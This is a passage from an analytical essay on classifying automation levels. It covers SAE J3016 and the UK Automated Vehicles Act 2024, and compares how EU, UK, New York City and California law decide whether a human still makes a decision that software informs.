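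The design still doesn't show that the car is ready. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* that the crash happened in a city where Tesla had no permit to run robotaxis. It is not known who was at fault. Neither the crash nor the lack of a permit would change the car's level under J3016, which depends on the production design.

### "Level 2+"

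Some companies want credit for more than level 2 without the responsibilities of level 3. The chipmaker Nvidia announced a "Level 2+" system in 2019, and other companies have since used the phrase for hands-free driving, automatic lane changes or the ability to follow a route through a city. A few now advertise "Level 2++". SAE International recognises neither term, and section 8.3 rules out qualified and fractional levels because they blur the division of roles.

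Marketers who add a plus sign to level 2 are describing a real difference. A feature that keeps a car in its lane on a motorway and one that can cross a city are both at level 2, and a buyer would reasonably pay more for the second. But the plus sign suggests that the driver is partly excused from supervising, when the driver's duty is the same. This adds to the confusion that Kim and colleagues found in the middle of the scale. J3016 already has a better solution, which is to state the operational design domain along with the level. The label "Level 2, on motorways and city streets" gives the buyer the information that the plus sign is supposed to convey.

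Carmakers may also have good reasons to stay at level 2. Audi presented a level 3 traffic-jam feature for its A8 saloon in 2017 but abandoned it in 2020 without ever activating it for customers. Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving* (2026) reports that the company has since introduced a level 2 hands-free feature. Mercedes-Benz brought a level 3 system to California and Nevada and promised that it could drive without supervision, but only on certain motorways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. Tesla's supervised level 2 software attempts far more kinds of driving, but Tesla made no such promise for it under any conditions.

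### A job that drivers can't keep doing

Even an honest level 2 label may describe an arrangement that doesn't work. In *Unsafe at Any Level* (2020), Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga criticised NHTSA for adopting SAE International's levels. A level 2 driver has to watch a system that usually works, perhaps for hours, and intervene immediately when it doesn't. Canellas and Haga argue that people can't sustain this, so level 2 gives drivers a job they are bound to do badly and makes it easy to blame them for the result.

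Psychologists have known about the problem since at least 1948, when Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. The volunteers missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. The experiment suggests that telling drivers to pay attention won't be enough. It doesn't prove that level 2 supervision is impossible, because driving is more varied than watching a dial and modern cars can use cameras to check where the driver is looking.

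Crash records also show that some drivers don't supervise Autopilot as level 2 requires. NHTSA examined 956 crashes in its Autopilot investigation, which it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or an obstacle when an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that let them do so little. Because the investigation covered only crashes, it can't show how often drivers supervise Autopilot successfully or whether these drivers would have done better without it.

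SAE International answers this kind of criticism in section 8.1 of J3016. J3016 is a convention for describing features. It imposes no requirements and implies no judgement about performance, and failing to meet the definition of a particular level doesn't make a feature unsafe. By the same reasoning, meeting the definition of level 2 is no evidence that a feature is safe. The new edition states that it is not a safety standard.

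This is a good defence of the document, since someone can describe a bad division of work accurately without recommending it, but it is a weaker defence of how governments use the levels. SAE International says one purpose of the standard is to help settle the scope of laws. Once a state exempts level 2 from its testing rules, the maker's description of the driver's job determines whether anyone reviews the system in advance. The United Kingdom has instead passed a law that sets a test of whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, so the maker's description is not final there.

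A regulator could also keep J3016 and ask makers for evidence that drivers can perform the role assigned to them. Before selling a level 2 feature, a company might have to show, with eye-tracking data from long trips, that ordinary drivers keep watching the road and take over in time. Tesla could still call its software level 2, but it would have to show that its customers could supervise it.

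## What does a reasonableness test ask, and when is it better than a precise rule?

A regulator who asks Tesla for evidence about its drivers still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Eliot's reasonableness test openly relies on such judgements, because whoever applies it must decide whether a rating fits the spirit and intent of the scale.

### Judging by the spirit of the scale

A reasonableness test makes extreme claims easy to reject. A vendor who rated a word processor at level 4 would fail, because a word processor does no legal reasoning. The test can also stop some tricks that get around precise boundaries. An agent that shows a "continue" button every 55 minutes stays within a one-hour limit, but a judge can ask what the limit was for and disregard the pause.

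Applying a reasonableness test requires knowing what the scale is for, and Eliot's scale has several purposes. He wants it to help buyers compare products, show researchers how the field is progressing and expose false claims. These purposes can favour different ratings. If a program drafts excellent contracts but a lawyer must approve each one, a researcher might reasonably rate it on its ability, and a law firm on how much work it leaves for the lawyer. Both ratings fit the spirit of the scale, so whoever applies the test has to decide which purpose comes first.

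Eliot lists ten characteristics of a sound scale, and two of them are hard to meet with his test. One is that the levels should be "differentiable". He thinks two levels that nobody can readily tell apart should probably be one. The test separates level 2 from level 4 well enough but does little to separate "simple" assistance at level 1 from "advanced" assistance at level 2. By his own reasoning, levels 1 and 2 are candidates for merging.

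Eliot's other characteristic is "foolproofness", by which he means that a vendor who overstates a level should face hurdles that make the claim easy to expose. A reasonableness test provides no such hurdles unless someone is responsible for applying it. The vendor finds its own rating reasonable, a competitor disagrees, and nobody settles the dispute. A standards body that rated submissions, as Eliot suggests, could settle it. The body would still need grounds for its ratings, but it could see more products than any buyer does and treat similar ones alike.

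His ban on fractional levels is compatible with the test. Courts regularly give all-or-nothing verdicts on matters of degree, such as whether a driver was careless. But a product halfway between levels 2 and 3 fits both about equally well, so the judge needs a way to break ties. Courts do this by giving one side the burden of proof. Legal AI vendors usually want the higher level, so a standards body could make them show that it fits and otherwise assign the lower one. For driver assistance, where Tesla wanted regulators to accept the lower level, the manufacturer should have to show that the lower level fits and otherwise be given the higher one. The ban also discards information, though buyers could learn more from a standards body's published reasons than from a rating of "2.5".

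### Clear cases and disputed ones

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why lawmakers can't avoid judgements like these by choosing their words more carefully. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is unclear. Hart called the settled cases the core of a word's meaning and the disputed ones its penumbra. Deciding a disputed case requires considering what the rule ought to achieve, because the answer can't be deduced from the rule alone.

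In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why every rule has disputed borderline cases. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they also haven't fully decided what they want. People who ban vehicles to keep a park peaceful may never have considered how much peace they would give up to let a child drive a toy electric car. Similarly, when Eliot put natural-language queries at level 2 in 2020, he had no need to decide what to do with a query that returns a finished legal argument.

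Lon Fuller replied to Hart in 1958 that a rule's purpose can matter even when its words are clear. He asked whether Hart's ban on vehicles in the park would stop veterans from putting a working military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but keeping it out seems pointless. Autonomy levels have the same problem. The label "domain-autonomous" fits the bank's nightly backup script exactly, yet few people would want an AI scale to rank the script above a coding agent.

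Fuller's example is a good argument for allowing exceptions, but nobody could rely on a rule's wording if a judge could always set it aside, even when it was clear. A standards body could reduce this problem by following clear wording unless the result would be absurd, and using the reasonableness test for disputed cases.

### When it pays to decide in advance

Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar, treated the choice as partly a matter of cost. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), he distinguished them by when the law gets its content. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, fixes its content before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves much of it to whoever judges the case afterwards. (J3016 is a standard in the engineering sense, but most of its boundaries are rules in Kaplow's sense.)

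Rules take more work to write than standards because the drafters have to investigate the problem in advance, but standards take more work to apply because someone has to investigate each case. Rules therefore tend to take less work overall when similar cases arise often, and standards when cases are rare or differ a lot.

For example, a body that certifies legal software might spend £500,000 on writing a detailed rule and then £500 on checking each product. A standard might cost only £50,000 to write but £5,000 per product to apply. For *n* products, the totals are:

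rule: £500,000 + £500*n*

standard: £50,000 + £5,000*n*

The rule and the standard cost the same when they cover 100 products. At 40 applications a year, a rule that lasted four years would cover 160 products and cost £270,000 less than the standard. If new technology made the rule obsolete after two years, it would cover only 80 products and cost £90,000 more than the standard.

Vendors who never apply also affect the result. Suppose 150 of them ask a lawyer what level their product would get, and the advice costs £1,000 less under a rule. That saves £150,000, so the rule becomes £60,000 cheaper overall even if it lasts only two years.

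The calculation leaves out mistakes, which can matter far more than administrative costs. A wrong rating for a drafting tool may waste a law firm's money, but wrongly telling drivers that they can stop watching the road may kill someone. The risk of mistakes doesn't automatically favour a standard. As Kaplow points out, rules can be complex, and a long rule with many exceptions may be more accurate than a judge who considers only two or three facts. A standard has the advantage when the judge will know things about the product that the rule's drafters couldn't have known.

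### The self-driving test in British law

This is usually true of self-driving cars. There are few types, their designs differ, and a regulator can study each one before the public uses it. The United Kingdom accordingly chose a standard. Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle satisfies the self-driving test if it meets two conditions:

1. Its makers designed or adapted it with the intention that one of its features would let it travel autonomously.
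2. It is capable of doing so, by means of that feature, safely and legally.

A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". It travels safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard", and legally if the risk of it committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The Secretary of State for Transport applies these tests for particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass on motorways in daylight and fail everywhere else.

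"Acceptably" is vague, so the Act requires the Secretary of State to prepare a statement of safety principles and pay particular regard to it. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. The "careful and competent" standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting.

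Part of the phrase's meaning is also settled, because British law already defines careless driving by comparison with a competent and careful driver. However, courts have mostly used that comparison to judge what one person did on one occasion. A fleet of automated cars might detect every cyclist but brake sharply for plastic bags, and past cases give little guidance on how to weigh one tendency against the other.

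Suppose a carmaker says that its customers can read on the motorway until an alarm sounds, but tests show that the car fails to detect stationary vehicles. The maker intends the car to travel without someone watching, but the car can't do so safely, so it fails the reasonableness test. Under J3016, poor test results alone would not change the level that the maker had assigned.

The maker's intention can still keep a car out of the scheme. If Tesla designs a feature for constant supervision, the feature doesn't satisfy the first condition, however well it drives. But Tesla would gain less from this than it did in California. The driver would remain legally responsible, and the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe new offences for companies that market driver assistance in ways that could make people think they needn't pay attention. *Tesla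 Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that Tesla has already given Full Self-Driving a more modest name in Europe, "Tesla Assisted Driving", and connects the change with the company's efforts to win approval.

If a car passes, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", whom the police can't prosecute for the way the car drives itself. The company that put the car forward is responsible for its driving. Some features may also qualify for use with no user-in-charge, and then a licensed operator oversees the journey.

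### Why the line is not an SAE level

Parliament followed *Automated Vehicles* (2022) rather than placing the boundary between two of SAE International's levels. The report came out of a long review by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland. It borrows much of the vocabulary of J3016, SAE's standard defining the levels, but does not tie its test to a level.

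One reason was that makers assign the levels according to what they intend a car to do, while the Law Commissions wanted a regulator to verify what it could do. They had also found that people, even those working in the field, understood the levels differently. Many thought, for example, that only a level 5 car could complete a trip without human help, though a level 4 car can do so if the whole trip is within its domain.

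The commissions also found the boundary between levels 3 and 4 less clear than J3016 suggests. A level 4 feature must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", which may be a stop in the car's own lane. J3016 separately describes a "failure mitigation strategy" for rare breakdowns, which may also be a stop in lane. A level 3 feature can sometimes reach a minimal risk condition, and a level 4 feature may have to resort to failure mitigation if, say, it loses its backup power. An engineer can explain the difference, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to prosecute someone.

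Neither level 3 nor level 4 matched what the commissions wanted from the person in the driving seat. At level 3, the user has to react to a burst tyre even without a warning, and the commissions thought this was too much to ask of someone allowed to stop watching the road. Even attentive drivers often handle a burst tyre badly, and 612 people died in American crashes involving blow-outs in 2019. Level 4 would have been too strict on makers, because they couldn't rely on the user to take over at all. Under the commissions' proposal, the user has to respond to a clear and timely request to take over, but not to anything else on the road. If the user doesn't respond, the car must at least come to a controlled stop.

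The commissions accepted that the technology varies by degrees but wanted a sharp legal line, because "humans either pay attention or they do not". They accepted vaguer rules on other matters. A United Nations regulation on lane-keeping systems gives users at least 10 seconds to take over, but research did not support a single figure for all roads and activities, so the commissions asked only for "sufficient time" and left each company to justify its choice to the regulator. They also refused to require every car to leave the traffic lane before stopping, since some motorways have no hard shoulder.

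The Law Commissions were much less tolerant of vague duties for users. German law expects a user to take over when "obvious circumstances" make it necessary, and Australia's transport commission proposed that users should respond without "undue delay". The Law Commissions objected that it was unclear what would count as obvious, and that undue delay would be hard to assess when someone might face serious criminal consequences. They seem right to be stricter here, because a driver who looks up from a book has no one to ask what the duty requires, whereas a company can spend months discussing "sufficient time" with a regulator before it sells a car.

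The commissions also changed their minds about remote supervision. They had first proposed that a car could count as self-driving while a worker elsewhere watched it on a screen. Many people replied that it was odd to treat watching from an office differently from watching in the car, and the commissions agreed. A remote worker may answer a car's requests for help, but if the car is safe only because she is ready to brake, it doesn't count as self-driving.

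The Act has one threshold, with two modes of operation above it. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), which proposes five levels for AI agents, nevertheless describes British law as relying on levels of autonomy. The Act supports the idea of shifting responsibility when a person no longer supervises, but it is not a precedent for a five-step scale.

### How far implementation has come

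The Act received Royal Assent in May 2024, but the Secretary of State can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the first statement of safety principles. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the government proposed ten principles and took comments until 9 September 2026. According to the ministerial statement *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the principles cover five themes: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. In 2025, the government said it expected to finish implementing the Act in the second half of 2027.

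*UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Wayve and Uber have already launched a "supervised autonomous" taxi service in London. Under the Act, a car isn't travelling autonomously if a supervisor is watching the road, ready to take over, so the service's label is a contradiction if its supervisors do this. The same cars might still satisfy the self-driving test later if the Secretary of State concludes that they could travel safely without the supervisor.

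Whether a taxi service is welcome depends on more than whether its cars pass the self-driving test. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) also treats congestion, accessibility and passengers' safety as criteria for consenting to a service. Keeping these questions separate makes the self-driving test easier to apply, because the Secretary of State can decide whether a car drives itself without considering whether London needs more taxis.

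### Making the results more predictable

A company about to spend hundreds of millions of pounds on a motorway feature will want to know in advance what "acceptably safe" means. The safety principles help by listing what the Secretary of State will consider, but they don't specify how much each factor counts. This leaves it unclear how to judge a car that, for example, reacts to hazards faster than any human but merges badly. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a transport technology association, still calls the draft "a strong and sensible foundation". This suggests that at least some of the industry can accept the uncertainty, though companies may also like a test that leaves them room to argue.

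Published decisions would reduce the uncertainty over time. Once the Secretary of State has authorised one motorway feature, the maker of a similar feature can compare the two, and a series of such decisions can make a standard almost as predictable as a rule. The Act requires a public register of authorisations, each of which must identify the feature and where and in what circumstances it may drive. But section 10 doesn't require the register to include refusals or reasons, so a company could see which cars had passed, but not how narrowly or why others had failed. Short published reasons would be more useful, even if the department had to leave out trade secrets.

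A safe harbour gives even more certainty. It is a precise rule that guarantees a favourable result to anyone who meets it and leaves everyone else subject to the general standard. American securities law, for instance, exempts share sales that don't involve a "public offering". A company can be sure its sale is exempt if it sells to no more than 35 investors outside certain wealthy or professional categories and meets some other conditions. A company with 40 such investors can still argue that its sale wasn't a public offering.

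A standards body for legal software could similarly guarantee an assistive rating to any product that can't send, file or sign a document itself and shows its sources for every legal claim. It would judge other products individually. Vendors would design products to fit the safe harbour, but this would do little harm if the conditions made the products safer. Requiring a lawyer to click "approve" would be a bad condition, because the lawyer could do so without reading the document.

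### Vendors' arguments and the choice of judge

Any standard gives vendors something to argue about, and rich vendors can hire better lawyers. The British scheme limits this advantage by making the company provide the evidence. According to the Department for Transport, safety assurance relies heavily on what companies tell the regulator, so the Act makes it an offence to misrepresent or withhold information that affects safety. The Secretary of State can also suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a car commits a traffic infraction or no longer satisfies the test. Eliot's test has no such penalties, and no standards body can withdraw a false rating.

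The result also depends on who judges. An outside certifier is clearly better than letting vendors rate themselves, but it matters who pays the certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities paid credit-rating agencies to grade them, and could switch agencies if they disliked the grade. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Certifiers of legal software who competed for vendors' fees would face similar pressure to be generous. A regulator could reduce that pressure by choosing the certifier itself and charging every vendor the same fee.

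The Secretary of State also has a conflict of interest, though not from competing for customers. The government that judges the cars also wants Britain to lead the industry. Under the Act, Parliament must approve the first set of safety principles, the Secretary of State must report every year on how authorised vehicles perform, and separate inspectors can investigate crashes. These checks should expose a pattern of lax decisions, though possibly only after the cars have been on the road for some time.

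Two careful judges with no stake in the result may still rate the same product differently. A certification body could measure how often this happens by giving the same evidence to two panels that don't know each other's ratings. If the panels often disagreed about a particular kind of product, the body would know it needed a precise rule there.

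## How do laws decide whether a person is still making the decision?

Lawmakers have tried both precise rules and open standards to determine whether an employee is still making the decision when software scores a loan applicant or ranks job candidates and the employee signs off on the result. This question is close to that of where assistive systems end and autonomous ones begin. The European Union and the United Kingdom use broad wording that regulators and courts interpret case by case. New York City and California have more detailed tests.

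### "Solely" automated decisions in the European Union

The EU adopted its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in 2016. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Under the 2016 text, an organisation could make these decisions only if the person explicitly consented, a contract made them necessary, or another law authorised them.

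A decision can be "solely" automated under Article 22 even if a person approves it. Otherwise, a bank could avoid the article by paying someone to click "confirm" on every refusal. European data protection regulators said in 2018 guidance, quoted in *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019), that human oversight has to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". They also said the person responsible for it needs the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who routinely applies the computer's results without influencing them doesn't meet this standard.

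The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered a harder case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and sells the scores to lenders. The lenders decided whether to grant loans, and their staff could in principle review an application and disagree with the score.

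The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that this ruling relied on the referring German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about its logic. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant would have to ask the bank for that information, and the bank may not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The CJEU sent the case back to the German court to decide whether national law allowed this kind of scoring.

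A rule based on whether an employee of the lender had approved each refusal would not have covered SCHUFA, but this open standard does. However, "strongly" is a matter of degree, and the rate at which lenders refuse people with low scores is an imperfect measure of how strongly they draw on the scores. If a bank refuses 95 per cent of applicants with low scores but also 90 per cent of those with high scores, the score makes little difference. Even if the bank accepts nearly everyone with a high score, its staff might be refusing people with low scores because of their low incomes, which also lowered their scores.

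A bank might also refuse almost everyone with a low score but carefully examine everyone else. By the CJEU's reasoning, the software would be deciding for the people it rejected and a person would be deciding for the rest, so the bank's lending process would not have a single level of autonomy.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but it required anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

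The Act also made less depend on whether a decision counts as solely automated. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now make most solely automated decisions if it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Before the Act passed, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that for most significant decisions it would remove people's right not to have a computer decide without meaningful human involvement. This objection would apply wherever Parliament had drawn the line between solely automated decisions and others.

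The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, gives more detail in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft that it published for consultation in March. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision early enough to affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
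- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

These criteria apply to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. If a company checks one refusal in ten, no person is involved in the other nine. Philip Young's original plan to check only a sample of Garfield's documents would be insufficient for the same reason, at least for any document that amounted to a significant decision about someone. Reviewing a decision only after a customer complains doesn't count either, because the company has already applied it.

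The ICO accepts that a person can rely heavily on automated data and still make the decision. In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly arrived late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. But if the manager issued a warning every time the system flagged someone, it would be hard to tell from the warnings alone whether she had considered each case.

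In the same section of the Act, Parliament set a much clearer test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. This test is easier to apply because an auditor could look for the step at which someone can intervene without checking whether anyone does. However, if an officer accepts 1,000 recommendations without reading any, none of those decisions is entirely automated, because the officer had the opportunity to reject each one.

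The Act also lets the Secretary of State specify, with Parliament's approval, cases that do or don't count as having meaningful human involvement. Ministers could use this power to create safe harbours for common cases.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that human review has two legal roles. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it can be a duty in its own right. A London council whose decisions fall outside the special rules for solely automated decisions may still be legally required to have someone review them.

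Employers seem to find the open standard hard to apply to themselves. The ICO spoke to 30 of them about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* (2026), the ICO concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many had described their tools as supporting human decisions. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this mistake is nationally, but it is understandable. A recruiter choosing from a shortlist of ten is making a real decision, and can easily forget that the software has already rejected 200 other candidates.

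### New York City's definition

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers hiring and promotion tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretionary decision. An employer that uses one must obtain an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers assistive tools as well as autonomous ones, so employers need to know how much assistance is substantial.

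The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection answered this in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool substantially assists or replaces a decision if the employer does any of the following:

1. It relies on the tool's output alone.
2. It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
3. It uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human decision.

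This is far more precise than "meaningful", but the second test can give odd results. Suppose employer A weights a tool's score at 30 per cent and seven other criteria at 10 per cent each. Employer B weights the same tool's score at 45 per cent and an interview at 55 per cent. The law covers A, because the score outweighs each of the other criteria, but not B, although the score counts for more in B's decisions.

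Few managers assign percentages to the factors they weigh. Someone who reads an application, sees a score of 82 and then interviews the candidate may not know which of the three mattered most, so the exact weighting the rule relies on may not exist. A manager who later has to describe the process to a lawyer also has an obvious reason to remember the interview as the main factor.

The department handled shortlists better. Its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law applies to screening at any stage. If a tool cuts 1,000 applicants to 100 without human input, it needs an audit even though a person chooses whom to hire. This rule avoids the problem with the legal search tool that showed a lawyer ten cases out of 4,000. The law doesn't apply when an employer uses software to find people who haven't yet applied.

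### The missing audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports tested whether job seekers could find the audits and notices that the law requires. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list based mainly on companies that had hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings for up to 30 minutes each.

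| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

If the students found no audit for an employer, that employer may still not have broken the law. It might not use such a tool, might use one in a way that the definition excludes, or might have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. The researchers therefore don't conclude that about 95 per cent of employers broke the law. They use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it. The students also submitted no applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

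There is some evidence that the definition contributed to the low numbers. When the researchers wrote to employers to check their findings, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company in the study published an audit but argued in a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Others announced that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which isn't enough for an exemption because a tool can be the largest factor in a decision without being the only one.

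But the 23 employers make up only 6 per cent of the sample, and nobody checked their answers. Some may have used no tool at all, in which case any sensible definition would have exempted them. So the study can't show how many audits a different definition would have produced.

Employers also had reason to keep their audits private because publishing a poor result could invite a lawsuit. An audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.6. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that employers published were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fell below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that hides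 an audit to avoid a lawsuit already knows that the law covers it, so a clearer definition would not lead it to publish.

Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results that December. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of them never reached the department. Employers that misapplied the definition, by mistake or on purpose, therefore had little reason to expect to be caught.

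The researchers recommend covering any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer claims to use it. This would stop employers from avoiding an audit by describing the score as a minor factor. It would also require audits of scores that nobody looks at, and remove employers' incentive to rely less on scores. Outsiders still wouldn't know which employers had such a tool. The city could fix that by making every employer above a certain size declare whether it uses one and, if it claims an exemption, explain why.

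Replacing New York's definition with vaguer wording would probably not have helped, because the British employers who misjudged their recruitment tools were applying an open standard. In both places, the company classifies its own process and holds the evidence that could prove that classification wrong.

### California's test of the reviewer

California's privacy regulator changed which systems its rules would cover several times while drafting them. National Law Review's *California’s Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* explains that a 2023 proposal covered systems that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part", which could include almost any business software. The next version covered only systems that replaced a human decision or were a key factor in it. The final regulations, which the agency's board approved in July 2025, cover only technology that replaces or "substantially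 replaces" human decision-making.

A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the three requirements for involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Unlike New York's tests, which concern the weight given to the score, all three requirements concern the reviewer.

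The table compares how three laws would probably treat a job applicant's score, assuming each law otherwise covers the tool and the employer.

| How the employer uses the score | UK: solely automated? | New York: covered? | California: covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained recruiter studies each application and may disagree, but the score is the largest factor | Probably not | Yes | No |
| The same recruiter gives an interview slightly more weight than the score | Probably not | No | No |
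| The recruiter may disagree, but approves every result without reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The recruiter has to follow the score | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The laws agree about people who rubber-stamp a system's output. They disagree about the first recruiter because New York's law is also meant to regulate influential assistance, while the other two mainly concern whether a person still decides. A vendor therefore can't tell whether its product is covered without knowing which law applies and how each customer will use the product.

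California's test does not specify how much analysis is enough. A recruiter who glances at an application for 20 seconds has arguably reviewed it, but it is less clear that she has analysed it. The regulations took effect in January 2026 but, as approved, gave businesses until January 2027 to meet the requirements for these tools. It is therefore too early to judge whether companies can apply the test consistently.

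### Why a signature doesn't settle it

All these laws have to deal with people who seem to be deciding but aren't. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues distinguish whether a human appears to be involved from whether one actually is, which gives four combinations.

| | A person can influence the case | No person can influence the case |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | "Manifest humanity": a doctor uses a scan to make a diagnosis | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a clerk delivers a result that she can't change |
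| **No person appears to be involved** | "Faux automation": a remote worker guides a delivery robot that seems to steer itself | "Full automation": a machine draws lottery numbers |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older object, such as the shutter sound on a phone camera. The clerk in the table, an example from Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, is similar. She works at a vehicle registration office and rejects a driver's digital insurance card because the rules require a paper one. The driver may think a good argument could change her mind, but she has no power to make exceptions. Her signature on the rejection shows that she was present, which fits either cell in the top row.

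However, the officials who wrote the rule about paper cards had already made the decision, so the clerk's lack of discretion doesn't prove that a machine made it. The ICO makes a similar distinction in its draft guidance. A shop's payment system that rejects certain types of card is applying a human decision, whereas a system that estimates whether a tenant is risky is making a judgement about that person. A reviewer with no discretion is therefore a warning sign mainly when the software evaluates people instead of applying a simple rule.

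A system can also seem more autonomous than it is. Google's telephone assistant, Duplex, booked restaurant tables in a convincing human voice. In 2019 Google admitted that a person had started about 25 per cent of the calls, and that someone intervened in about 15 per cent of those that began automatically. A customer who rated Duplex by listening to it could easily have put it at too high a level.

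The four combinations explain why a signature isn't enough, but they don't provide a boundary. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge that discretion comes in degrees and that their table leaves these out. A clerk who may override one result a month, with her manager's permission, could reasonably go in either column.

### Evidence that a review is real

Time records can show that a review was impossible. If one employee approves 2,400 applications in an eight-hour day, she has an average of 12 seconds for each, which isn't long enough to read a CV and consider the score. Longer times prove much less, because she might open a file and go for lunch, or spend ten minutes copying the software's reasons into a form. A fast review can be genuine if the case is easy, such as when an applicant for a surgeon's job has no medical degree.

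Job descriptions and permission settings can show that a reviewer has the authority to disagree with a software score, but not that she can use it freely. A company might let her accept a score with one click but require a two-page explanation to reject it. Her manager might also blame her for every override that turns out badly and never for a bad decision that followed the score. An investigator would learn more by asking what happened to employees who had disagreed. If nobody ever had, they may have been afraid to, or the scores may have given them no reason to.

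A careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same rate of changed outcomes, even though this rate seems more direct because it measures what reviewers do. In a hypothetical example, software makes 1,000 decisions, of which 30 are wrong. A careful reviewer finds and changes those 30, while a careless one changes 30 without checking which are wrong.

| | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who changes decisions at random |
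|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 24 | About 1 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 6 | About 29 |

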